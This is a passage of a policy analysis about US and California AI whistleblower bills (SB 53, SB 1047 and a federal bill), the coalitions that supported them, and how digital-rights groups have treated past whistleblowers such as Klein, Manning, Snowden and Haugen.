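At the hearing on 11 September, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position on the bill. He replied that he couldn't speak for them and they weren't there. Anthropic's lobbyist had just spoken in support, but Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are on none of the three lists.

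A large company can oppose a safety bill without publicity by leaving the criticism to its trade association. But members may not agree with everything the association writes. The July letter had a heading about "competing viewpoints in industry", so it would be wrong to treat it as the position of any one company.

The hearing produced almost no debate about the whistleblower rules. According to the CalMatters transcript, CalChamber's witness referred legislators to her organisation's letter to save time. Representatives of TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress then briefly endorsed her comments. None of them responded to Wiener's statement that the whistleblower protections, unlike most of the bill, would also apply to smaller models.

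The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defended the rules after Dixon worried that people with bad intentions would ignore the law. Bauer-Kahan answered that whistleblower protections would help the good people inside AI companies reveal dangers that others wanted to hide. But she named CalCompute as the one part of Wiener's work that everyone should agree on.

The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The next day it passed the Assembly with 59 votes in favour, including Dixon's, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). These votes are less useful than the Senate's as a measure of support for whistleblower protection, because by then most of the bill was about transparency.

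### Support for the federal bill

Reactions to the federal bill are better evidence of attitudes to whistleblower protection, because the bill contains nothing else. Six organisations endorsed it when the senators introduced it, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons. Three of them, the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Anti-Fraud Coalition, focus on whistleblowers and fraud. The other three, Encode, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, work on AI policy.

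They supported it for somewhat different reasons. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's president wanted insiders to be able to protect investors as well as the public. Encode's Sunny Gandhi emphasised national security and said the engineers and researchers closest to AI systems are the first to notice dangerous vulnerabilities.

None of the six was a digital-rights group, but that changed later in 2025, when 22 organisations wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill. The signatories, listed by the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, included:

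- the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which works on privacy and free expression online;
- Demand Progress, which campaigns against surveillance and for an open internet;
- Public Knowledge, which works on internet access, copyright and free expression.

Civil-liberties groups and AI safety advocates such as Encode and Secure AI Project signed the same letter about a bill whose only major provisions were whistleblower protections. This is the best evidence of common ground between the two camps.

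The letter's argument was also broad enough for both. Its examples included models released without proper safeguards and former employees who had revealed data about harm to young people online. The signatories wrote that these disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal", which a group that doubted AI would ever cause a catastrophe could still agree with.

The coalition extended beyond technology policy. The National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and the National Decency Coalition all signed. All six original endorsers except the Center for AI Policy signed too.

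Only eight of the 22 signatories were also on the September list for California's SB 53, counting Tech Oversight's national and California organisations as one. CDT, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge were not among the eight. Some of the other signatories may not work on state bills, so their absence from the California list doesn't suggest that they preferred the federal text.

It is harder to tell who opposed the federal bill. The names come from press releases by two of its sponsors, who had no reason to advertise critics. The Senate committee hadn't held a hearing where opponents might have testified. The lack of named opponents is therefore weaker evidence that nobody opposed the bill than California's empty opposition list in April, which came from a committee that would have printed any objections it received.

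### The groups missing from the record

The table shows the recorded positions of several organisations that might have been expected to take an interest and, for comparison, some that did take a position. "Not listed" means only that an organisation's name does not appear in any of the three California analyses, or among the endorsers and signatories named by the two senators' offices.

| Organisation | What it is | SB 53 | Federal bill |
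|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Digital-rights group | Not listed | Not listed |
| ACLU | National civil-liberties group | Not listed | Not listed |
| ACLU's California affiliate | State civil-liberties group | Not listed | Not listed |
| Mozilla | Maker of the Firefox browser and advocate of open-source AI | Not listed | Not listed |
| Open Source Initiative | Nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition | Not listed | Not listed |
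| Hugging Face | Platform for sharing AI models | Not listed | Not listed |
| Meta | Technology company that has published open-weight models | Not listed | Not listed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups | Not listed | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Local civil-liberties group | Support | Not listed |
| Center for Digital Democracy | Privacy and consumer group | Support | Not listed |
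| CDT | Digital-rights group | Not listed | Support |
| Demand Progress | Digital-rights group | Not listed | Support |
| Public Knowledge | Digital-rights group | Not listed | Support |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Support | Not listed |

None of the first eight can be counted as a supporter, as neutral or as having ignored the provisions. They may have published statements elsewhere or spoken to legislators privately, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz could have relied on trade associations to speak for them. An organisation can also study a bill carefully and still decide not to register a position.

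Some civil-liberties groups therefore accepted AI whistleblower protection, but it is not established that the two most prominent, EFF and the ACLU, did. The evidence is even weaker for open-source organisations. None of the three in the table, Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative and Hugging Face, is on record supporting either measure, and the objections on behalf of open models came from business associations.

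Some individuals from opposing camps agree on whistleblower protection. In a 2024 essay for *Time*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst and prominent critic of SB 1047, joined Kokotajlo, who had supported the bill, in calling for more transparency from AI companies and legal protection for their whistleblowers. But the two men were writing for themselves, before either SB 53 or the federal bill existed, so the essay can't establish what they or others in their camps thought of those bills.

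## What have digital-rights groups done for whistleblowers?

Digital-rights groups have used whistleblowers' evidence in lawsuits, supported their appeals, and built software to keep them anonymous. Most of these whistleblowers exposed government secrets, usually through the press. But one of EFF's most important sources was a technician at a private telephone company.

### Mark Klein and the secret room

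Mark Klein worked for AT&T for 22 years. In 2003 the company moved him to a building on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where he maintained the connections between AT&T's network and the rest of the internet. He found that the fibre-optic cables on the seventh floor also ran down to a cabinet of splitters on the sixth, which divided the light signal in two. One copy of the traffic went on to its destination, and the other went into room 641A, which only workers with clearance from the National Security Agency (NSA) could enter.

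Klein had no clearance, so his evidence came mainly from the wiring. In a statement published as CorpWatch's *AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, he said the circuits didn't need the cabinet, which weakened the signal. He concluded that its only purpose was to let a third party examine the data. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the Federal Communications Commission, gave expert evidence for EFF. According to EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*, which summarises both men's testimony, the room's equipment was well suited to capturing and analysing large volumes of data.

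Klein retired in 2004. In late 2005 the New York Times reported that the NSA was spying inside the United States, and on 20 January 2006 Klein turned up unannounced at EFF's office. EFF's lawyers had heard rumours of mass surveillance for years, but Cindy Cohn, then EFF's legal director, recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that nobody had been willing to go on the record, let alone provide documents. Eleven days after Klein's visit, EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in Hepting v. AT&T.

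EFF found Klein a separate legal team instead of representing him itself. It needed him as a witness, and his interests might have conflicted with the customers' if AT&T had sued him or the government had prosecuted him. Klein also took his evidence to major news outlets, congressional staff and at least two senators, according to EFF's obituary of him.

### The fight over Klein's documents

AT&T asked the court to seal the documents and make EFF return them. It argued that courts should protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. It also relied on a confidentiality agreement that it said Klein had signed, much as an AI company might rely on an employee's contract.

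EFF replied in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to the Motion of Defendant AT&T Corp. to Compel Return* (2006) that Klein had obtained the documents at work, long before anyone planned a lawsuit, and had offered them to EFF without being asked. It argued that his agreement couldn't bind AT&T's customers because they had never signed it. EFF also claimed a First Amendment right to use the documents, because the Supreme Court treats lawsuits to defend constitutional rights as a form of political expression.

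EFF's broadest argument was that courts should not enforce a confidentiality agreement when an employer is using it to hide its own wrongdoing. This is close to the principle behind SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected reports. However, EFF was accusing AT&T of crimes, and its argument would be weaker for an AI employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. One decision that EFF quoted referred more broadly to "matters of substantial concern to the public", but the same sentence excluded trade secrets and other legitimately confidential information. An AI company would probably put its unreleased models in that category.

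Judge Vaughn Walker refused to make EFF return the documents but barred it from disclosing them to anyone else, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Civil Minute Order* (2006). Salon's *AT&T can't silence whistle-blower* (2006) reported that the order did not stop Klein himself from sharing them.

A Justice Department lawyer told Cohn that the documents might be classified even though they weren't marked that way, which would make it illegal for EFF to have them. EFF's staff looked up the possible prison sentence. AT&T threatened to sue Klein too, but never did.

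### How Congress ended the case

In the summer of 2006, Walker refused to dismiss the case. By then customers had filed more than 50 other lawsuits against telephone companies. In July 2008, after a long fight, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave the companies retroactive immunity.

The immunity is in section 802 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the older law that Congress was amending. Section 802 requires a court to dismiss a lawsuit against a company for helping the government gather intelligence if the Attorney General certifies that certain conditions are met. He can certify, for example, that the company acted under a court order or a directive from his office, according to Willamette Law Online (2011). He can also certify that the alleged surveillance never took place, according to EFF's history of the case. The certification can be secret. Attorney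 General Michael Mukasey filed one in September 2008, and Walker dismissed Hepting and dozens of similar cases the following June.

EFF and the ACLU's California and Illinois affiliates planned an appeal, according to the ACLU of Illinois's *Judge Rules Telecoms Have Immunity Under Unconstitutional FISA Amendments Act*. On appeal, the customers argued that Congress had let the Attorney General change a law's effect without a vote, given him legislative power without proper limits, and interfered in pending lawsuits. The court upheld the immunity in December 2011, partly because customers could still sue the government, as EFF noted in its timeline. In October 2012, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

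EFF had already used Klein's evidence in a second lawsuit, Jewel v. NSA, against the government. That suit didn't stop the surveillance either. In its obituary for Klein, EFF wrote that Congress and the courts had let both him and EFF down.

### Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama commuted most of the sentence in January 2017.

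The ACLU and EFF filed briefs supporting Chelsea Manning's appeal in 2016. The ACLU challenged her convictions under the Espionage Act, which does not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. EFF focused on her conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Manning was allowed to read the diplomatic cables she leaked, but she had downloaded them with a program the Army hadn't approved. EFF argued that breaking a workplace computer rule isn't hacking.

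The Army's appeals court upheld her convictions in 2018. But three years later, the US Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in Van Buren v. United States, holding that people don't break the relevant part of the law by misusing information they are entitled to access. An AI company would therefore find it harder to accuse an employee of hacking for copying test results she was allowed to open. It could still accuse her of breaking her contract or taking trade secrets.

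Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he went to Russia. Ben Wizner of the ACLU became his legal adviser, and in 2016 the ACLU, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch campaigned unsuccessfully for a pardon.

The ACLU used Snowden's disclosures in court, much as EFF had used Klein's. One of the first documents the journalists published was a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the surveillance programme affected it, which earlier challengers of secret surveillance had struggled to do. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law didn't authorise the programme, and Congress voted the next month to end it.

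### SecureDrop

The Freedom of the Press Foundation is a nonprofit that supports journalists and their sources. Its founders in 2012 included John Perry Barlow, who co-founded EFF, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The foundation raised money for stenographers at Manning's court-martial because the military wasn't publishing transcripts. Snowden joined its board in 2014.

The foundation also maintains SecureDrop, an open-source system for sending documents to news organisations. The programmer Aaron Swartz wrote the original version, working with the journalist Kevin Poulsen, and the foundation took it over in 2013.

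Each news organisation runs SecureDrop on its own servers. A source connects through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through several other computers. She uploads her files and receives a random passphrase, which lets her return for replies without giving a name or email address. The server encrypts the files. In the standard setup, a journalist carries them to a computer that holds the key to open them and never connects to the internet.

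SecureDrop tries to prevent retaliation by making a source hard to identify, whereas SB 53 and the federal bill give workers a legal claim after an employer retaliates. If only five employees opened a leaked file, their company can still question all five. An AI employee caught this way would have no claim under SB 53 or the federal bill if her company retaliated against her for sending the file to a journalist.

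SecureDrop shows that some open-source developers care enough about whistleblowers to build tools for them. But a developer can want newspapers to receive leaks safely without having an opinion about employment law.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen's case is a closer comparison because she exposed a technology company rather than a government programme. Before leaving Facebook in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussions, which she gave to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the Wall Street Journal. She alleged in her complaints to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors about harms it knew its products caused. The Dodd-Frank Act already covers this sort of report.

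Haugen's policy advice was harder for digital-rights groups to support. In October 2021 she told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should change Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what users post, to make companies responsible for how their algorithms rank posts. EFF has long defended Section 230 because it expects websites that fear lawsuits to remove lawful speech. Later that month, House Democrats introduced a bill to remove the shield for some harmful recommendations, and EFF opposed it.

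An AI employee could create the same difficulty by revealing a real danger and then calling for a ban on open-weight models. EFF or an open-source group could defend her right to report the danger and still oppose the ban.

### The Defend Trade Secrets Act

The closest legislative precedent for the AI provisions is the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which Obama signed on 11 May 2016. Its main purpose was to make it easier for companies to sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, where they had previously needed special permission, according to The District Sentinel's *Obama Signs into Law New Corporate Whistleblower Protections*.

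Section 7 of the Defend Trade Secrets Act added an immunity for whistleblowers. Its champions were Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy, then the senior Democrat on Grassley's committee, according to Government Accountability Project's *President Signs "Defend Trade Secrets Act"* (2016). Grassley later introduced the AI whistleblower bill. The National Whistleblower Center endorsed the senators' proposal in December 2015, warning that whistleblowers were being threatened with counterclaims, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *"Defend Trade Secrets Act" Signed into Law* (2016).

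The immunity covers both civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It applies when someone discloses a trade secret:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law;
- in a complaint or other court document filed under seal.

The whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, which makes it broader than SB 53. Employers must tell their workers about the immunity. A company that leaves the notice out of a worker's contract can't claim extra damages or attorney's fees if it later sues that worker for taking trade secrets.

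Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project thought the immunity filled a gap. He told The District Sentinel that earlier US whistleblower laws protected people only from harassment at work, while the new one also stopped lawsuits and prosecutions meant to punish them.

If the Act had existed in 2006, its immunity might have covered Klein's disclosures to EFF. The immunity doesn't require the attorney to represent the whistleblower, and EFF gave the documents to the court under seal. The immunity would not have covered his disclosures to news outlets. AT&T might also have sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, because the immunity refers only to trade-secret law.

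The immunity matters for AI employees because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects them from trade-secret lawsuits. Suppose the safety evaluator in the pathogen example gives the test results to California's Attorney General. If she suspects the company has broken its published safety framework, she is reporting a suspected violation of law, and the 2016 immunity should protect her. If she believes the model is dangerous but the company has followed every law, SB 53 still protects her from retaliation, though the immunity may not apply. She would then have to argue that a lawsuit over the test results was itself retaliation.

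The federal bill might not close this gap, because an "AI violation" needn't be illegal. The company could still say that she had not reported a violation of law.

### How critics of the Act treated the immunity

Some critics of the Act welcomed the immunity. *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016), a post on the Princeton technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker, called it "welcome but limited". Its author, an active opponent of the Act, still wanted Congress to scrap the law.

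His main objection was that the immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press or the public. It helps only if officials want the information and will act on it, which he doubted. It also doesn't help someone who wants to show that the law itself is wrong. He cited the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance in which much of the scandal was that the conduct was legal. AI employees who see a danger that no law forbids have a similar problem.

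He also worried about a clause that withholds the immunity from acts that are "otherwise prohibited by law", such as accessing material without authorisation. An employer might write strict access rules into its contracts and then accuse a whistleblower who broke them of hacking. The Van Buren decision has since made that accusation harder to sustain.

Lawyers for employers had the opposite concern. Law360's *New Whistleblower Protections Could Endanger Trade Secrets* (2016) warned that a competitor might obtain a whistleblower's documents from the government through a freedom-of-information request, though it acknowledged that federal law already exempts trade secrets from such requests. SB 53's exemption from public-records requests addresses most of this concern in California.

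EFF's view of the immunity is not established. Its views on trade-secret law are clearer from its campaign against the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the US and other Pacific countries were then negotiating. In talking points against the agreement, EFF (2015) warned that vague language on trade secrets could make criminals of people who revealed corporate wrongdoing through a computer system. In a separate analysis of a leaked draft, EFF objected that it had no safeguards for journalists, security researchers or whistleblowers who obtained information without criminal or commercial intent.

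TPP negotiators later considered letting countries protect whistleblowers who exposed a violation of law. LinuxSecurity's *New TPP Leaked Text Reveals Countries Weakening Resistance to Copyright Maximalist Proposals*, apparently a copy of an EFF post, treated this as a sign of resistance to the American proposal but called the protection "narrow".

While the European Union was debating its own trade-secrets directive, EFF doubted that exceptions for journalists and whistleblowers would survive the negotiations. The final directive, adopted in 2016, did protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. EFF therefore wanted trade-secret laws to include exceptions for whistleblowers, but it also defended disclosures to the press, which the American immunity doesn't cover.

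### Does this record predict support for AI whistleblower laws?

The table compares the recipients in the four cases with those in the federal AI bill, which has the longer list.

| Whistleblower | Main recipients | Recipients the federal bill also covers | What digital-rights groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | EFF, news outlets, Congress | Members of Congress | Used his evidence to sue AT&T and the government |
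| Manning | WikiLeaks | None | Supported her appeal |
| Snowden | Journalists | None | Advised him, sought a pardon and challenged the surveillance in court |
| Haugen | SEC, Congress, Wall Street Journal | SEC and Congress | EFF opposed the kind of liability law she recommended |

The record is weak evidence of how these groups view laws against retaliation. None of the four cases was about a worker trying to get her job back. Klein had already retired when he went to EFF, and EFF's clients were AT&T's customers. EFF and the ACLU were fighting mass surveillance before Klein and Snowden gave them evidence of it, so their work on those cases may reflect their commitment to privacy more than an interest in employment law.

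The groups also have reasons to distrust official channels. The federal bill protects reports to the Attorney General, but in Klein's case the Attorney General filed the certification that ended the lawsuit. Reporting to the government is more promising when a company alone is creating the danger than when the government is involved, as it would be for an engineer on a military AI contract. Civil-liberties groups are probably more interested in that engineer's work than in most.

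EFF's position on secrecy contracts is a better guide. EFF argued in court in 2006 that an employer shouldn't be able to use a confidentiality agreement to hide wrongdoing. Both AI texts would stop companies from enforcing agreements against protected reports. If EFF objected to that part of either text, it would have to abandon its 2006 position, at least where the worker was reporting a crime.

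The record is less useful for predicting a group's position on a whole bill. The Freedom to Tinker author liked the whistleblower section of the Defend Trade Secrets Act but opposed the Act, and a group could do the same with a broad AI safety law. That is less likely with the federal AI bill because it deals only with retaliation, and three digital-rights groups have already endorsed it. EFF could join them without contradicting its record, but it could also decide that a law that doesn't protect going to the press does too little for people like Klein.

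## Why was there so little opposition?

Open-source groups most likely left the whistleblower provisions alone because the provisions don't stop anyone from publishing a model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put conditions on publishing the largest models, and open-source developers fought it hard. Its whistleblower clause seems to have attracted much less criticism. Other explanations fit some of the same facts, though. For example, some groups may have been busy with other bills.

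The puzzle concerns open-source and civil-liberties groups, because business associations did object to SB 53's whistleblower rules.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. No model was known to be that large at the time. The most advanced models had used about a tenth as much compute, according to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

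Under the version in that analysis, a developer needed to have in place, before training a model, a written safety protocol, protection against theft and misuse, and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to put reasonable safeguards in place. From 2028, it would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

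The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A company that planned to publish a model's weights would have to get this decision right the first time.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The law firm Fisher Phillips says SB 1047 imposed strict liability (liability without fault). That seems too strong for the June version, which required "reasonable" safeguards and banned only "unreasonable" risks.

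A senior executive also had to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders claimed in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the claim arose from the perjury rule, which punished people for lying about a model's design or testing.

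### What open-source developers objected to

In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, objected that the bill didn't explain how the required shutdown switch could work once somebody else had downloaded the model. The Alliance acknowledged that nobody had yet published a model trained with 10^26 operations, but it still feared that the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

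In June the Privacy Committee proposed limiting the kill-switch requirement to copies under the developer's control, which would exempt downloaded models. Wiener later cited changes like this and a new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as evidence that the bill reflected open-source concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

The argument over liability continued after the amendments. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, published the month the Assembly voted, objected that developers would be liable for other people's harmful modifications and misuse. Meta argued that fear of this liability would make developers less willing to publish their models.

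The Privacy Committee had noticed a version of this problem. Under the June text, the original developer of a covered model remained responsible for it unless another company fine-tuned it using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. But fine-tuning can change a model with far less training. The committee compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples. Those examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against further training by others up to the threshold.

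Supporters of the bill replied that it would cover almost no startups. Opponents answered that startups build their products on free models from larger companies and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing models.

Small developers also worried that the rules might reach them directly later. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an essay on an AI education site, warned that the bill's new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change the amount of fine-tuning that would bring a developer under its oversight. The June text allowed the agency to do this from 2027. The agency couldn't change the $100 million minimum for training a new model, but that minimum didn't apply to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

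Some objections had little to do with open source. An early version of the bill exempted developers from many duties if they could show, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. In May, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published a letter in which a business coalition also objected to requiring a safety determination before training. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The June amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

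Open-source groups were still unhappy that August. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they appreciated his team's willingness to listen but wanted the bill improved so that it wouldn't harm the open-source community. As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked him to consider the "serious harm" it might do to open source and to pursue alternatives.

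Civil-liberties groups were less hostile to SB 1047. The Privacy Committee's June 2024 list records EFF and Oakland Privacy as "support if amended". In a letter that March, EFF (2024) contrasted CalCompute, already in the bill, with rules for developers that it found abstract and confusing. Civil-liberties groups as a whole therefore did not fight SB 1047 and then change their minds about SB 53.

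### SB 1047's own whistleblower clause

The June version of SB 1047 protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the bill's rules, but not those who reported dangers that didn't involve a violation. The Right to Warn letter had come out earlier that month, and the Privacy Committee opened its analysis by quoting it. Wiener agreed to expand the clause.

By August, employees could tell the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about any model capable of causing critical harm, according to The Markup, and the clause also covered companies' contractors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Privacy Committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders felt silenced by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She wanted the protections to extend beyond the known risks of AI.

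Daniel Kokotajlo supported SB 1047 partly because of this clause. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. It is doubtful that the June text would have done either, because it applied only to developers of covered models, and even the best models of 2024 were about a tenth of the required size.

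Hardly anyone in the industry attacked the clause. The Markup found that the technology giants had "said little" about it, even in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to legislators. Google declined to comment. OpenAI pointed to an earlier statement that its policy protected employees who raised issues, including with government agencies. The Privacy Committee quotes a passage from CalChamber's June letter in which the group complained about vague requirements, harsh penalties and liability for other people's misuse, but not about whistleblowers.

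This evidence concerns companies and their associations. The open-source complaints that The Markup describes are about publishing models and liability for their use, but a group's letter could have mentioned whistleblowers without the news summary including it.

The companies may also have stayed quiet to avoid embarrassment, which wasn't a concern for open-source groups. Vox had exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements only that May, so OpenAI would have looked bad arguing that its employees had too much protection. Trade associations don't have this problem, and in 2025 CalChamber, TechNet and the CCIA attacked the whistleblower rules in SB 53.

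### Comparing SB 1047 with its successors

Wiener seems to have reused SB 1047's whistleblower clause in SB 53. In the March 2025 draft archived by AGORA, the definition of an employee includes contractors who deal with "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". These terms come from SB 1047, and the new draft never defines them. Wiener kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute but dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the new agency.

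The opposition disappeared with them, at least for a while. In June 2024, the Privacy Committee listed 19 organisations that opposed SB 1047 and two more that would oppose it unless it changed. As of April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had received no opposition to SB 53.

The lists are a poor measure of open-source opinion, though. None of the 21 opponents listed in June 2024 was an open-source organisation, although *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), from the AI company Answer.AI, had appeared in April. An open-source group's absence from the SB 53 lists is therefore weak evidence that it had no complaints. Another public campaign like the one in August 2024 would have been hard to miss, but a private objection or a critical blog post could easily have gone unnoticed. At least one critical essay, *More on SB 53*, did appear.

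Votes in the Legislature don't help much in measuring opposition to the whistleblower rules either. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, despite industry objections. It passed the early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0 and the final version by 29 to 8, according to Fisher Phillips. The final whistleblower rules protected fewer employees than the early ones, so the eight senators who voted no were probably objecting to something else.

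There are at least seven plausible explanations for the lack of open-source and civil-liberties opposition. The table lists what would count against each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The provisions don't restrict the release of models | Open-source groups attack a bill that only protects whistleblowers, or accept one that restricts release |
| Thresholds spare small developers | They attack a bill with high thresholds, or leave alone a bill with none |
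| SB 53 offered public computing | They attack a bill that offers it, or leave alone a bill that doesn't |
| The target is secrecy at large companies | Groups that campaign against corporate secrecy object or stay silent |
| The provisions fit commitments to free speech and workers' rights | Free-speech groups and unions object or stay silent |
| The legal form is familiar | Critics attack the provisions as a novelty |
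| Critics were busy with other bills | Critics study the provisions and explain why they accept them |

The next table sets out the features of the four texts that matter for these tests.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans some releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown requirement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Threshold for developers | 10^26 operations and $100 million | $100 million | 10^26 operations | None |
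| Public computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-source groups | Objected publicly | No recorded position | No recorded position | No recorded position |
| Civil-liberties and privacy groups | EFF and Oakland Privacy: support if amended | Oakland Privacy: support | Oakland Privacy and two others: support | CDT, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge: support |

Four texts are too few to decide between seven explanations, especially because Wiener removed so many features of SB 1047 at once. But they can show that some explanations are insufficient on their own, and the reasons critics gave in 2024 help in assessing the others.

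### Freedom to publish

The explanation based on release fits all four texts, since open-source groups objected to the one that could have stopped a developer from publishing and have no recorded objection to the other three. It also matches what critics said at the time. The AI Alliance wrote about shutting down models that other people had downloaded, and Meta wrote about being blamed for what users did with its code. A rule against firing an employee who talks to the Attorney General creates neither problem.

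SB 53's September version is a slightly harder test, because its reporting rules regulate release without banning it. This time the concern about modified models came from business associations, in a letter. Open-source groups may therefore tolerate some paperwork around a release as long as it can still go ahead.

Even so, this explanation is an inference. Mozilla and Hugging Face gave reasons for objecting to SB 1047, but neither has publicly said it accepts the whistleblower provisions because they don't restrict releases. A whistleblower's report could also make a release harder in practice, for example by alerting a regulator that has other powers to stop it. An open-source group that considered this might be more worried than the lack of opposition suggests.

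### Thresholds

Thresholds can't be the main explanation. Open-source groups fought SB 1047 even though its thresholds were high, and there is no record of them opposing the federal bill, which has no thresholds.

Thresholds failed to reassure people in 2024 because the worry was largely about what big companies would do. Users had downloaded Meta's Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. A startup that relied on Llama had reason to care about a law that might make Meta stop publishing it, even if the law would never apply to the startup. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, gives Meta little reason to withhold its models.

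In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047's thresholds for covering only the largest and most expensive models, saying that smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The federal bill is a weaker test than it looks, however, because it has never left committee. If it gets a hearing, open-source developers may worry about what losing a case would cost a small startup and ask for an exemption. Thresholds could still help keep small developers from opposing a bill that is likely to pass.

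### Public computing

CalCompute probably doesn't explain why there was so little opposition. It would give academics and startups computing power they can't otherwise afford, which makes it an obvious concession to open-source developers, but SB 1047 offered it too and still met opposition. The federal bill offers nothing similar, yet it won support from three digital-rights groups.

CalCompute was also an uncertain benefit. In the March 2025 draft, the CalCompute section would take effect only if the Legislature funded it, and a consortium would then start by writing a report.

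EFF's 2024 letter suggests that the group liked CalCompute but disliked the rules for developers. By March 2025 Wiener had removed nearly all of those rules and kept CalCompute, so SB 53 looked much closer to what EFF had wanted. Yet EFF isn't on the list of supporters, so CalCompute wasn't enough to win its support. EFF might have disliked something in the whistleblower rules, decided that a bill with no opponents didn't need its help, or not got round to endorsing it.

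Oakland Privacy moved from "support if amended" to full support. CalCompute may have helped, but the removal of the rules for developers would explain the change just as well.

### Corporate secrecy, free speech and workers' rights

SB 53's supporters presented it partly as a free-speech measure. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that innovation happens when people have both resources and "the freedom to speak their minds". The sponsors told the same committee that AI companies' contracts often limited nearly every disclosure that the law didn't explicitly protect. An organisation that dislikes corporate secrecy could easily agree with this.

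The federal bill is the best evidence for this explanation. CDT, Demand Progress and Public Knowledge all endorsed the bill and signed a letter complaining about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. The groups stated this reason themselves, although it concerns danger more than speech.

Opposition to secrecy explains some groups' support for the provisions better than it explains other groups' silence. If it were decisive, open-source groups should have endorsed the provisions too, since their whole approach to AI is based on openness, but none of the best-known ones has a recorded position.

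Trade union support is also hard to interpret, because the unions may have backed SB 53 and SB 1047 mainly to regulate AI companies. No union was on the April 2025 list of SB 53's supporters, which predates the bill's transparency rules. One union that joined later, the California council of the Service Employees International Union, had already supported SB 1047 in June 2024. The federal bill is better evidence of a labour motive, because it deals only with retaliation and the National Employment Law Project supported it.

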